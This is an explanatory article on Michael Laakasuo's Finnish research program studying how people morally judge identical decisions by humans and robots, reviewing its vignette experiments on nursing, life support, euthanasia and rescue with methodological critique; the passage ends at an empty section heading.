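# Michael Laakasuo's Moralities of Intelligent Machines research program

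## The research group, its questions and how its experiments work

Moralities of Intelligent Machines (MOIM) is a Finnish research program in moral psychology, the study of how people judge right and wrong. It examines how ordinary people view the morality of robots and AI systems that make decisions about human lives. It also covers technologies that so far exist mainly in fiction, such as mind upload, which would copy or transfer a person's mind into digital form. The cognitive scientist and social psychologist Michael Laakasuo started the program at the University of Helsinki in the mid-2010s and now continues it at the University of Turku.

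In most of the experiments, people read a short story in which a human or a robot makes a hard decision, and then they rate that decision. The ratings often differ between humans and robots even when the decision and its consequences are identical. Laakasuo calls this the human-robot moral judgment asymmetry, or the asymmetry effect. His group has looked for it in stories about nurses who medicate patients by force, doctors who switch off life support and rescuers who choose whom to save. The group has also tested whether a robot's appearance affects the ratings. Other studies examine who approves of mind upload and sex robots.

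### From a science competition to a research program

Before he studied robots, Laakasuo worked on friendship, decision-making in poker, intergroup relations and the evolutionary psychology of disgust, according to a short biography, the Karel Čapek Center's *Michael Laakasuo*. The robot project took shape in 2015 as an entry in the Helsinki Challenge, a competition that the University of Helsinki held to mark its 375th anniversary. The competition's team page, *Moralities of Intelligent Machines*, lists five members besides Laakasuo: the philosopher Mikko Salmela, Markus Jokela, Jussi Palomäki, and the doctoral students Marianna Drosinou and Nils Köbis. Palomäki and Drosinou are still among his co-authors.

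The group's first questions were about blame. If a care robot gives a patient medicine and the patient dies, do people blame the robot, the person who handed it the medicine, or the administrators who bought the robot? The team planned to show people videos of robots making fatal mistakes and ask them to write essays in response. Laakasuo also wanted to know what happens to the urge to punish. "But how do you punish a machine? By kicking it to pieces?" he asked in the University of Helsinki's *How do you punish a robot?*. The team reached the final, and by then he was talking about founding a new discipline, the moral psychology of robotics. The University of Helsinki's *Do we demand higher moral standards of robots than we do of ourselves?*, an article from that stage, opens with a nurse robot whose patient refuses medication. The group turned that case into one of its main experiments,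 using written stories instead of videos.

The *Moralities of Intelligent Machines* project ran at the University of Helsinki from 31 August 2016 to 31 August 2023, according to its official record. Two private Finnish foundations, the Kone Foundation and the Jane and Aatos Erkko Foundation, have supported the work. The Research Council of Finland, the state agency formerly called the Academy of Finland, funds the successor project at Turku, where Laakasuo was a university lecturer by May 2025.

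That successor is New Moralities of Intelligent Medical Technologies (NU-TECH), which runs from 2024 to 2028 with a grant of 550,000 euros, according to its Research.fi funding record. The project aims to develop a model that predicts from first principles when and why people find a decision by a medical robot or AI less acceptable than the same decision by a human. It also adds virtual reality to the written stories, so that participants can watch a future decision-maker at work.

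*Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) is the largest publication to credit the grant so far. It reports eight experiments, which still used written stories. The journal received the manuscript on 15 June 2024, two days after the council approved the money, so the team had probably run most of the experiments before NU-TECH began. The paper also credits the Tiina and Antti Herlin Foundation, the state's Strategic Research Council and departmental grants at partner universities. The team was still some way from having its predictive model. When the paper appeared, Laakasuo said in the University of Turku's *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less* (2025) that it was "still a scientific mystery" which decisions set off the asymmetry effect.

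The laboratory's newest results, from 2026, come from studies in which participants imagined that a human or robot cashier had mistakenly charged them too little. Some read that the cashier learned quickly from reported errors, others that it learned slowly. According to the University of Turku's *Are you willing to steal from a robot?*, published on 2 October 2026, people were more dishonest with the slow learner, but only when it was a robot. *Robots' Ability to Learn from Errors*, a conference poster from May by Buttazzoni, Drosinou and colleagues (2026), reports a related online survey in which people were more willing to report the billing error to the store when the robot could learn. These studies measure how people would treat a robot, while the program's usual question is how people judge a robot's choices. The university presents them as work of the MOIM laboratory, not as NU-TECH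 results, and they have no medical content.

### Should a machine decide, and did it decide well?

Other researchers began studying the moral judgment of machines at about the same time, and three of their studies show the scope of the field that Laakasuo's group works in.

Bertram Malle and colleagues (2015) used a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway vehicle will kill several people unless someone diverts it toward one. Either a human or a robot controlled the switch. According to *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, participants found it more permissible for the robot than for the human to sacrifice one person to save four. They blamed the human considerably more for acting than for not acting, but blamed the robot nearly equally either way. Laakasuo and his co-authors treat this as the first observation of the asymmetry effect.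 The effect does not always appear. The same review cites work by Komatsu and colleagues in which neither the agent nor the choice changed how wrong people thought the act was.

Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2018) asked whether people want machines to make moral decisions at all. They found that people are generally averse to it, and traced this aversion to mind perception, which is how much people think an agent is capable of thought, planning, feeling and pain. On this account, people consider robots unfit to decide about life and death because they see robots as having less of a mind than humans.

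The Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, was an online game in which players chose whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes failed. Players in 233 countries and territories made about 40 million choices. The results show these preferences and how they vary by region. The game had no human driver for comparison, so it cannot show whether people hold machines to a different standard.

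Bigman and Gray ask about the decision-maker, which a person can judge before any decision has been made, while Laakasuo asks about the decision itself. Someone may dislike the idea of a robot doctor and still think it chose rightly. In *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023), Laakasuo argued that these two attitudes affect ratings differently. A general aversion to machines should lower the ratings of all their decisions, but he finds that people accept some robot decisions as readily as human ones and rate others lower. He and his colleagues concede in the 2025 paper that it would be surprising if aversion to machines and the asymmetry effect were unrelated.

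The meaning of "asymmetry" varies. The group defines it broadly as any difference in how people judge identical decisions by humans and robots, so it can cover opposite findings, such as robots being judged more leniently than humans in one story and more harshly in another. *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 study of AI advisers in military decisions, uses "Human–Robot asymmetry" more narrowly to mean that people blame humans more for harmful action and robots more for harmful inaction.

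### Robots as a new category

Laakasuo offers an evolutionary explanation for why people judge robots oddly. He argues that human moral intuition evolved among other humans, at a time when nothing made of lifeless material moved about and responded like a living creature. *Moral psychology and artificial agents (part one)* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2021) describes robots and AI as a "new ontological category", a basic kind of thing that evolution did not prepare the mind for. The idea comes from earlier work on child development and human-robot interaction, including a 2011 paper by Peter Kahn and colleagues.

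The fullest step-by-step version of the argument is in a Finnish paper by Laakasuo, Visala and Palomäki, *Kuinka ihmismieli vääristää keskustelua tekoälyn riskeistä ja etiikasta* ("How the human mind distorts discussion of AI's risks and ethics"). It argues that people sort what they meet into kinds such as predator, pet, plant or tool, mostly without noticing, and reason differently about each kind. They reason about agents, meaning humans and some animals, in terms of wants and beliefs, and about objects in terms of physical forces. A robot is an artefact that behaves like an agent, so people put it in whichever existing category its appearance suggests, such as animal, toy, tool or child. This is why they wince when someone kicks a robot dog. The category then misleads them, because the machine runs on algorithms and probabilities, which untrained people handle badly. With schooling and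 long practice, the paper suggests, people might form a category that fits.

The group applied this account to public debate in a 2021 English-language paper, *Socio-cognitive biases in folk AI ethics and risk discourse*. It argues that intuitive thinking did not evolve to deal with something like AI, which makes it harder for the public to take part in deciding how to govern it. The Finnish article describes two of the resulting errors. One is to treat an algorithm as a perfectly rational authority. The article gives the example of a 2017 United Airlines flight on which an algorithm picked a passenger to give up his seat. No one in the crew questioned the choice, and security staff dragged him off the plane, leaving him with a concussion and a missing tooth. The opposite error is to see AI as a tool that only does what someone programmed it to do, although a machine-learning system can be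 too complex for anyone to understand how it works.

The airline case is an anecdote, and ordinary obedience to company rules would explain the crew's behaviour just as well. A bigger problem is that the evolutionary account as a whole would fit almost any pattern of results. It gives a reason to expect theories about how humans judge humans to fail when the agent is a robot, but no reason to expect harsher judgment in one story and equal judgment in the next. Laakasuo and his colleagues accept this, writing in the 2025 paper that no existing theory can predict which decisions will produce the asymmetry effect and that the field has to map the conditions first.

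### A typical experiment

The mapping relies on vignette experiments, in which people read a short story with one or more randomly varied details and rate what happens in it. The first experiment in the 2025 paper is a good example.

The researchers wrote four versions of a story set in 2051 about a patient in a coma. The doctor was either a human or a robot, and either switched off life support or kept it on. Psychologists call this a 2 by 2 design. Each participant read one version, chosen at random. Random assignment spreads religious people, robot enthusiasts and everyone else about evenly over the four groups, so a large difference in the groups' ratings most likely comes from the version they read.

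Participants then rated their agreement with six statements on a scale from 1 ("Totally Disagree") to 7 ("Totally Agree"). Three of the statements expressed disapproval, for example "It is morally wrong to carry out such a decision", so the researchers reversed their scores, turning a 2 into a 6. The average of the six scores is the person's moral approval score. Averaging reduces the effect of noise in any single answer, provided the statements measure the same thing. Cronbach's alpha, the usual check on this, was 0.89 out of a maximum of 1, which is high.

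The questionnaire also included checks for attention, comprehension of the story and joke answers. Of 720 recruits, 628 remained after the exclusions. The task took about four minutes.

The team preregistered all eight experiments, publicly filing its hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. Preregistration normally stops researchers from presenting a chance finding as a confirmed prediction, but it offers less protection here. Laakasuo and colleagues say readers should treat the studies as exploratory, since "none of our hypotheses held true consistently". They also refined the rules for excluding participants as the work went on, though they report essentially the same results with everyone included.

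### Reading an interaction

Researchers test for an asymmetry effect by checking whether the data contain an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor (human or robot) depends on another (which decision was made). Suppose, for example, that a human or robot shop guard catches a teenager stealing food and either calls the police or lets the teenager go. The table gives two possible sets of average approval ratings, using invented numbers.

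| Invented result | Decision | Human guard | Robot guard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General aversion | Calls the police | 4.8 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| General aversion | Lets the teenager go | 4.6 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| Asymmetry effect | Calls the police | 4.8 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Asymmetry effect | Lets the teenager go | 4.6 | 4.5 | 0.1 |

Under general aversion, the robot is rated a full point lower whichever decision it makes, so the interaction, which is the difference between the two gaps, is 1.0 minus 1.0, or zero. Under the asymmetry effect, the interaction is 1.2 minus 0.1, or 1.1 points, because readers object to a robot that calls the police but hardly mind one that shows mercy. Pooling the two decisions would hide this distinction. The robot's overall average would be 1.0 point lower under general aversion and 0.65 lower under the asymmetry effect, and both results would look like plain dislike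 of robots.

This is why the group insists on including both decisions. Laakasuo and colleagues criticize a 2021 study by Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer for including only one. In its story, an agent unknowingly pollutes groundwater. When no harm followed, people judged the robot's act as more wrong than the human's. Because the study had no version in which the agent decided otherwise, the result could reflect either pattern in the table.

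The researchers test real data with analysis of variance, which checks whether the difference between the gaps is larger than chance would produce. Detecting small interactions requires many participants. For the life-support story, the team aimed for 150 people per version, which it calculated would give an 80 percent chance of detecting an interaction that explains 1 percent of the variation in ratings. On a scale like this one, an interaction of that size is a difference of roughly half a point between the gaps. The scale can also distort the results. If nearly everyone approves of one decision, the ratings cluster near 7 and leave little room for a gap between human and robot.

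### Who takes part

The group has recruited participants at pop-up laboratories in public libraries, where visitors fill in a questionnaire. It has also used Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), online services through which people do short tasks for pay, and a commercial survey company for some Finnish samples. Czech colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through a website called Pokusní králíci (roughly "guinea pigs") and circulated the survey at science fiction conventions.

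None of these is a random sample of a population. In the 2025 paper's first experiment, 67 percent of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and people who attend science fiction conventions have presumably thought about robots more than most. The comparison between story versions is still fair, because participants are randomly assigned to them. But the general public might react more or less strongly than these participants did, which is one reason to repeat a story in another country and language.

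Koverola and colleagues (2022), from the same group, built the General Attitudes Towards Robots Scale to measure the views of robots that people already hold. It has 20 statements in four sets of five, covering comfort around robots, unease around robots, hopes for what robots will do for society, and worries about their effects on society. Measuring these separately is useful because a person can expect robots to benefit the health service and still not want one in the room.

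Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge the standard weaknesses of vignette studies: convenience samples, distance from real life, and participants who guess what the researchers hope to find. They add that the field has not agreed on which stories to use or what to ask about them, so results from different laboratories are hard to compare. Distance from real life is probably the most serious problem. Participants spend a few minutes considering a machine that does not exist, know it only from a few paragraphs, and have no relative in the hospital bed. Virtual reality could make the scene more vivid, but the patient would still be imaginary.

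## Robots that force medication or switch off life support

The group began its first medical case with interviews in nine Finnish care homes, whose residents might one day meet a nursing robot. Between October 2017 and June 2018, an anthropologist interviewed 30 residents aged 69 to 97 and read them a story in which a robot nurse medicates a patient by force. Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues report in *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (2023) that most residents reacted with aversion or fear. The patient's loss of control upset them so much that many forgot the nurse was a robot.

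When the interviewer asked how they would feel about a human nurse, opinions split. Some thought a human would be worse, because she would know what she was doing. Many others said they could at least ask a human for her reasons. One 85-year-old man said he trusted another person more because that person was "a mammal like me". The project had started with the question of blame, and here two thirds held the supervising doctor or the robot's programmer responsible. Many were unsure who was ultimately responsible, but they were adamant that it was not the robot.

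### Forced medication

The experiments used nearly the same story. In 2035 a patient in compulsory treatment refuses a medicine, and the chief physician has told the nurse that the patient must take it. The nurse is either Lena, an experienced human, or Lena-X, an advanced robot. Lena knows from experience, and Lena-X from its database, that the patient could do without the medicine. The nurse either forces the patient to take it or disobeys the order and leaves the patient alone. Participants rated the nurse's actions on ten statements, including that the actions were morally right, that they were inhumane and that they respected the patient's rights.

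In the first experiment, 135 visitors to a public library in Espoo rated the robot 0.97 points below the human on the seven-point scale when the nurse used force. When the nurse left the patient alone, they rated the two about equally. The researchers then added details to the story to see whether the gap would go away.

| Participants | Detail added to the story | Human's lead when the nurse uses force |
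|---|---|---|
| 135 library visitors | None | 0.97 |
| 981 people online | Nurse is competent | 0.58 |
| 981 people online | Nurse is incompetent | 0.68 |
| 267 library visitors | Patient is unchanged the next day | 0.56 |
| 267 library visitors | Patient dies the next day | 0.70 |

The gap of 0.97 is probably an overestimate. Only about 34 people read each version, and small experiments that detect an effect tend to exaggerate it. The later figures average a little over 0.6.

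The competence experiment added a passage describing the nurse either as precise and praised by colleagues or as someone who constantly made mistakes. Praising the robot's work did not close the gap between its ratings and the human's, which suggests that people did not rate the robot lower because they assumed it was bad at its job. Participants preferred an incompetent human nurse to follow the doctor's order and a competent one to defy it, but they showed no such pattern for the robot.

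Laakasuo and colleagues conclude from this that an agent's character matters when people judge humans but not when they judge robots. Their data support a weaker claim, because competence raised the ratings of both kinds of nurse and the analysis found no significant difference in how much. A companion experiment with 403 Finnish participants, recruited through student unions, varied how well liked the nurse was, and this affected only the human's ratings. But the unpopular human was sometimes late and disliked overtime, while the unpopular robot had a battery that needed constant recharging, which is not a character flaw.

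In their later paper on life support, Laakasuo and colleagues misreport this evidence. They write that low competence weakened the asymmetry in the forced medication experiments, but the published gap was slightly larger for incompetent nurses than for competent ones. They may have been thinking of the popularity experiment, where the usual pattern appeared for well-liked nurses but not for disliked ones.

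The next experiment tested moral luck, the tendency to judge a decision by its outcome, even when that outcome is due to chance. In half of the stories, the patient died of a sudden illness the next day, with no stated link to the medicine. Participants approved less of the nurse's decision when the patient died, whether or not the nurse had used force, but using force still reduced approval more for the robot than for the human.

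### Orders as an excuse

The last nursing experiment varied who gave the order, an idea from research on military drones. Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz borrowed the plot of the film *Eye in the Sky* for *AI in the Sky* (2019). Commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists preparing a suicide bombing, but a child is in the blast zone. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI either launches the missile or cancels the strike.

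Between 80 and 83 percent of participants thought each agent should launch. Yet they blamed the pilot more than the machines for cancelling and slightly less for launching. Malle and colleagues suggest that people see a pilot as part of a chain of command, so they partly excuse him for following orders and blame him more for refusing them, whereas they see a machine as further outside the hierarchy. When the commanders gave the pilot full authority to decide, the extra blame for cancelling shrank from over 20 points to 8.5 on a 100-point scale, but this change fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers excluded everyone who rejected the idea of a machine as a moral agent, so the results describe only people who accept it. In the first study, they excluded 29 percent of those who read about the AI and 51 percent of those who read about the drone.

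In the hospital version, 500 people read that either a human doctor or an AI doctor had ordered the forced medication. The robot nurse again scored lower than the human nurse for using force, whichever doctor gave the order. The nurse that scored highest was a robot that defied an AI doctor. Laakasuo and colleagues infer that people want robots that can disobey orders for the sake of a principle, such as a patient's right to decide about their own treatment.

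That may be right, but every version of the nursing story contains an order, and respecting the patient always means defying the doctor. A human nurse who uses force may get some credit for following orders, like the pilot who launches, while the robot gets none. Testing this would require a story with no order, not one that replaces the human doctor with an AI. A smaller problem is the wording. The human nurse "decides" while the robot "calculates", which could make the robot seem colder just when the decision is harsh.

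A study from outside the group comes close to the missing test. *Ethics 4.0*, by Soares and colleagues (2023), adapted Lena's story for 524 participants, mostly from Brazil and Portugal. Lena, human or robot, explains why the medicine matters, then either accepts the patient's refusal or tells the patient she will have to take it. Nobody uses force, and no doctor has ordered Lena to override the patient. As in Finland, participants preferred the nurse who accepted the refusal. The researchers had also predicted higher moral acceptance for the human nurse than for the robot, but they did not find it. Since the adaptation removed both the force and the doctor's order, either could be what turns people against the robot.

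### The patient in a coma

In the story of the coma patient, Andy has been unconscious for five years. A doctor, human or robot, judges that he will most likely never wake up and decides what to do with his ventilator. The doctor acts alone, so there is no superior whose order could excuse the decision.

The 628 English-speaking participants approved of switching off life support 0.76 points more when a human did it than when a robot did. For keeping Andy alive, Laakasuo and colleagues found no difference between human and robot. A Czech version with 301 participants showed the same pattern, with a gap of 0.52 points for switching off life support. The two gaps may not really differ, since their margins of error overlap so much (0.48 to 1.04 for the English speakers, 0.14 to 0.90 for the Czechs). If they do, the science fiction fans among the Czech participants could explain the smaller gap.

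The team next used stories in which an adviser recommends switching off life support and a decision-maker reviews the case and switches it off. Approval was highest when both were human, lower when an AI advised a human doctor, even though the doctor made the final decision, and lowest when an AI advised a robot. The difference between the highest and lowest approval was 0.81 points among 285 Finnish speakers and 1.04 among 401 English speakers.

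Participants in these two Finnish samples read only about switching off life support, so their answers could reflect a general dislike of medical AI. This limits the comparison across languages. The English and Czech experiments show the full asymmetry effect, but the Finnish life-support data show only that people prefer an all-human team. The Finnish evidence of asymmetry comes from the nursing story.

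A larger experiment, with 1,154 English speakers, added the decision to keep life support on and the team missing from the earlier work, a human advising a robot. Approval of switching off again fell as AI took over more of the work, while approval of keeping life support on stayed flat. However, the interactions behind this pattern each explained well under 1 percent of the variation in ratings, and one barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). Every participant rated both endings, but the published figures imply that the analysis treated the two ratings as if they came from different people. A more suitable analysis could easily change the p = 0.049 result.

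### Competent and explainable machines

If people object to the robot because they doubt its judgment, they should object less when told it is good at its job. Another 1,089 participants read about a doctor who was either highly competent or error-prone. When the doctors were competent, the human's lead over the robot for switching off life support shrank to 0.15 points, which was not statistically significant. But the human now led by 0.47 points for keeping life support on, where earlier experiments had found no lead.

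Laakasuo and colleagues take this as a sign that perceived incompetence explains part of the asymmetry. That is a fair reading for switching off life support, but doubts about a robot's ability cannot explain why people would mark down an excellent robot for keeping a patient alive. With the two competence levels combined, participants favoured the human to a similar degree for both decisions, which looks more like general aversion than an asymmetry effect.

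The last experiment tested whether people approve more of an AI's decision when its method is easy to explain. All 1,097 participants read about a highly competent AI doctor that switches off life support. Some were told that it used an easily explained method, such as a decision tree, and others that it used one that is hard to explain, such as a deep neural network. The story also gave the AI's past accuracy, which varied between 77 and 97 percent. Approval was 0.21 points higher for the explainable method, a difference that accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in approval. About 12 percentage points of extra accuracy offset the effect of a method that was hard to explain.

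In this experiment, people slightly preferred an AI whose method they could follow. Laakasuo and colleagues write in the abstract that limited explainability partly explains the asymmetry effect, but the experiment cannot show this because it had no human doctor, a gap they concede later in the paper.

### When the patient asks to die

According to the 2025 paper's abstract, the asymmetry effect disappeared in active euthanasia of patients who were awake, for example when a doctor gives a lethal injection or removes a respirator "on the patient's demand". The University of Turku repeated this claim in its press release, using the lethal injection as its example.

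The results do not support the claim about lethal injections. In this experiment, 830 people read about an elderly, terminally ill patient who can hardly breathe and repeatedly asks to die. A human or robot doctor does one of four things: never starts treatment, removes the respirator, gives pain relief that causes death as a side effect, or sedates the patient to cause death. Participants approved of the human more than the robot in every case except the removal of the respirator. The robot's worst result was for deliberately fatal sedation, which is the closest of the four to a lethal injection.

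Even the respirator finding is weak. The human still scored 0.29 points higher than the robot, with a margin of error from −0.11 to 0.70, so the true gap could be as large as the Czech one. The human-robot gap also did not differ significantly between the four procedures. With about 100 people per version, one non-significant gap among four is not good evidence that the patient's request makes a difference.

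The stories also include no doctor who refuses the request, so the human doctor's lead over the robot could simply reflect a dislike of robot doctors. Laakasuo's group criticized Stuart and Kneer's groundwater study for the same problem.

### Why the robot loses approval

The team pooled the data from all the life-support experiments except the one on explainability. Involving any AI lowered approval of switching off life support by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect. In the pooled data, approval of keeping life support on was slightly higher for AI, which none of the separate experiments had found. The method assumes that every experiment measures the same effect. That is doubtful because the results changed with the doctor's competence, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the published margins.

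Because no hypothesis had held up consistently, Laakasuo and colleagues "gave up on formal theory-driven hypothesis testing". They also don't present the experiments in the order they ran them. The explanations below are therefore best read as ideas that came after the data.

Laakasuo explains these results mainly by patient autonomy. This fits the nursing story well, since the robot loses approval exactly when it overrides a refusal. It fits Andy's case less well, because nobody knows what he would have wanted, and five more years on a ventilator could violate his wishes as much as switching it off. The patient who asks to die is a harder case for this explanation. Granting that request respects the patient's autonomy, so if autonomy explained the results, people should approve of a robot doctor as much as a human one. They approved of the robot less in three of the four procedures.

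One of the journal's anonymous reviewers suggested caution under uncertainty, which fits the coma results better. Switching off life support by mistake kills someone who might have woken up, while keeping it on by mistake leaves time to reconsider. People who trust a robot's prognosis less than a human's would therefore want the robot to choose the safer option. This explains why the gap appears only for switching off, and why it nearly closes when the robot is known to be competent. It does not explain the gap that then opens for keeping life support on. It is also hard to apply to the nursing story, where the doctor has called the drug imperative and giving it might look safer.

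Another idea, which the group also discusses in its sea-rescue studies, is that people penalize robots mainly for making the worse of two choices. Forced medication fits this idea because it was the less popular option. But switching off life support was the more popular option in the English and Czech experiments, and the robot still lost approval for it. The paper acknowledges this reversal but later counts the life-support results in favour of the idea, adding that it is not always clear in advance which decision is worse. The idea can't predict anything if researchers can identify the worse choice only by seeing where the robot lost approval.

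A simpler explanation can also be only partial. People may object more when a robot takes drastic steps against someone's body, such as forcing a drug on a patient or switching off a ventilator, than when it leaves things as they are. But the robot also lost approval when it never started treatment, at the patient's own request.

Research from other laboratories suggests that results also depend on which question participants are asked. Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, review studies of life-and-death decisions and conclude that people impose the same norms on humans and machines when asked what each should do. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 participants, using stories about medicine, driving and the military in which a human and a machine both contributed to harm. People blamed whichever agent had broken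 a norm, whether human or machine.

This does not refute the Finnish findings, because blaming someone for a harmful outcome is different from disapproving of their decision. Andy's doctor and Lena both face choices on which reasonable people disagree, and people may give a human more benefit of the doubt in such cases than when someone has plainly broken a rule. An experiment could test this by giving the hospital a clear policy on forced medication and seeing whether the gap in approval between Lena and Lena-X closes.

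## Robots that choose whom to save, and the effect of their looks

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as the robots become more humanlike, but that liking drops sharply when a robot looks almost human. This drop is called the uncanny valley. Laakasuo's group asked whether people also think worse of a moral decision when a creepy robot makes it, an effect the group calls the moral uncanny valley.

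The program's studies use stories like the trolley problem. The utilitarian decision is to sacrifice one person to save more, and the deontological decision is to sacrifice no one, even if more people die.

### One decision, four faces

In *Moral Uncanny Valley* (2021), Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis placed a picture of the decision-maker beside each story. The picture showed a man, Honda's robot Asimo, the android Sonny from the film *I, Robot*, or "iClooney", a blend of Sonny and a human face. In earlier tests, people had found the man and Asimo likable, Sonny somewhat creepy and iClooney very creepy. The instructions mentioned only "an agent", so participants could tell who was deciding only from the picture.

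Each participant saw one agent, which made the same kind of decision in every story. Participants rated each decision from 1 ("Very Immoral") to 7 ("Very Moral"). In the first experiment, 150 visitors to a library in Espoo took part, about 19 for each combination of agent and decision. In the second, 398 people took part online, about 50 per combination.

Both groups rated the decisions of the two creepy robots, Sonny and iClooney, lower than those of the man and Asimo. The average gap was about 0.7 points in the library and 0.4 online. The paper reports 1.37 and 0.81, twice the actual gaps, because it adds the averages for the man and Asimo and then subtracts those for both creepy robots. The agent's decision mattered more than its looks, with online participants rating deontological decisions 1.1 points above utilitarian ones.

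Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people accept moral decisions from a robot that clearly looks like a robot as readily as from a human. The published contrast pools Asimo with the man, so it does not test this directly. The experiments also used only two pictures on each side of the contrast, so the two pairs could differ in something besides creepiness. For instance, some participants may have recognised Sonny. The researchers doubt that this mattered because the unfamiliar iClooney scored about the same, but they had made iClooney from Sonny's picture.

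Psychologists disagree about what causes the uncanny valley. Some evolutionary accounts propose that people see an almost-human face as a sign of disease, while another theory proposes that it reminds them of death. Laakasuo and his co-authors favour a third explanation, in which people struggle to sort the robot into one category and find the struggle unpleasant. In the University of Helsinki's *The appearance of robots affects our perception of the morality*, Laakasuo asked: "is it an animal, a human or a tool?" This fits his wider view of robots as a new category. Both iClooney and Sonny are hard to classify, which might also explain why iClooney's decisions did not score significantly below Sonny's, although iClooney was creepier.

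### From faces to whole bodies

Laakasuo returned to the question in 2023 with full-length photographs of four real robots and a man. In the main experiment of *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, 624 online participants rated the agent's creepiness, likability, trustworthiness, morality and mind, then judged its decisions in the dilemmas. Two of the robots, a very mechanical-looking one and a lifelike android, were creepier than the others.

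Appearance had no overall effect on the ratings. Participants rated the two creepy robots lower than the man and the most likable robot when the decision was utilitarian, but higher when it was deontological. Laakasuo had not predicted the deontological result and knew of no earlier report of it. A simple comparison like the one from 2021 gave 0.65 for utilitarian decisions and 0.70 in the opposite direction for deontological ones, so the average gaps were only about a third of a point.

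This replicates half of the original finding at best. The 2021 paper combined the two kinds of decision and found lower ratings for creepy robots. Combining them in 2023 would have given an overall effect of almost exactly zero, since the two effects cancel out. Laakasuo suggests that the results differ because the robots' bodies were varied instead of their faces, or because the earlier samples were too small to reveal the opposing effects. But the 2021 online experiment had nearly as many people per condition as the new one, and it showed no sign of opposing effects. The new effects are also statistically fragile, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05.

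The mechanical-looking robot contributed most to both patterns, which fits poorly with the theory that people mark robots down for seeming to fall between human and machine. If that were the reason, people should have marked the android down most. Creepiness fits the result better than confusion about categories.

A second experiment, with 221 library visitors in Espoo, used computer-generated faces that ranged from human to robot and found no uncanny valley effect. Laakasuo had expected this, because the same faces had not made people uneasy in an earlier study, and he concludes that the effect occurs only with realistic pictures. The evidence for that is thin, because the estimate was 0.14 with a margin of error from −0.53 to 0.82, which just includes the 0.81 from the 2021 online experiment. The write-up may also contain a mistake, since the average, spread and reliability of the ratings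 are identical to those published for the 2021 library experiment, although the numbers of participants and stories differ.

### The lifeguard's choice

In the group's sea-rescue experiments, both options involve action. In the trolley problem, the deontological choice usually means doing nothing, so people who dislike that choice may only be objecting to the robot's inaction. *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) uses a story in which two drunken motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat. All three fall into the cold water and drift apart. A human or robot lifeguard can reach either the pair or the fisherman, but not both.

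The lifeguard can rescue the pair, which saves more lives, or the fisherman, the one person who did nothing wrong. Unlike the nurse in the forced medication story, the lifeguard has no orders to follow.

The first 216 participants, recruited through student mailing lists in Helsinki, approved of the robot 1.01 points more when it saved the fisherman than when it saved the motorboaters. The difference for the human lifeguard was 0.31 points, which was not significant. The researchers then recruited visitors to a Helsinki library to test whether the robot's body or its intelligence mattered.

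In one experiment with 186 participants, the robot was either an android that could think independently like a human or a floating drone that only followed its programming. When the lifeguard saved the drunken pair, the android scored 0.72 points below the average of the drone and the human. Another experiment, with 266 participants, swapped the descriptions, so that the drone could think independently and the android could not. Both robots then scored lower than the human for saving the pair, the drone by 0.53 points and the android by more.

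The android lost approval whether or not it had a humanlike mind, while the drone lost approval only when it had one. This suggests that both form and intelligence matter, but neither experiment tested all four combinations of the two. The two drones therefore have to be compared across separate samples, which is less reliable than comparing them within one experiment, especially with only about 30 to 45 people per version. These participants also read descriptions rather than seeing pictures, so the results provide little evidence about whether the android seemed creepy.

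When the researchers reduced the motorboaters to one, so that both choices saved a single life, the difference in how people judged robots and humans disappeared. The 446 online participants strongly preferred saving the innocent man, whether the lifeguard was a robot or a human. Sundvall and his co-authors suggest that people judge both alike when the right choice seems obvious.

About 19,000 people rated the robot's options on a seven-point scale in a survey on the website of Yle, Finland's public broadcaster. Their ratings depended heavily on whether the motorboaters were to blame for the crash. When the motorboaters were drunk, saving the fisherman scored 6.32 and saving the two motorboaters scored 2.94. When a motor fault had caused the crash, the scores were 4.93 and 5.10, so the extra life barely mattered. The survey had no human lifeguard for comparison, and everyone answered the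 questions in the same order.

Three larger, more controlled experiments followed, all comparing a human with an android. Each participant now rated both possible rescues. The researchers varied who was drunk in the stories, which separated the number of lives from guilt.

| Participants | Whom the lifeguard saves | Human's lead over the android (acceptability, 1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 912 English speakers | Two drunken boaters, not one innocent fisherman | 0.06 (not significant) |
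| 912 English speakers | One drunken fisherman, not two innocent boaters | 0.69 |
| 811 Czech speakers | Two drunken boaters, not one innocent fisherman | 0.40 |
| 811 Czech speakers | One drunken fisherman, not two innocent boaters | 0.76 |
| 915 English speakers | Two boaters, when all or none are drunk | 0.05 (not significant) |
| 915 English speakers | One fisherman, when all or none are drunk | 0.49 |

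Sundvall and colleagues conclude that people judge a robot's bad decision more harshly than a human's, but judge good decisions by the two about equally. The table mostly supports this. The gap in favor of the human is largest when the rescuer saves one guilty person and lets two innocent people drown, which both favors the guilty and saves fewer people. Pooling the experiments, they found that people rated the human 0.29 standard deviations higher than the robot for saving the guilty, and a non-significant 0.06 higher for saving the innocent.

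However, the result that started the series did not hold up well. The early participants objected when a robot saved the two drunken boaters, but the 912 English speakers judged the android and the human almost identically for that choice. In the last experiment, the researchers expected the android's least acceptable decision to be saving the fisherman when everyone was drunk, but participants objected more when everyone was sober.

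Sundvall and his co-authors suggest that a bad choice counts more against a robot because people sympathise with a human who has to make a terrible decision, but expect a machine without emotions to get it right. They also point out that a human lifeguard risks drowning. Participants may have given the human credit for going into the water at all, regardless of whom the lifeguard saved.

### Do people object to a missing mind?

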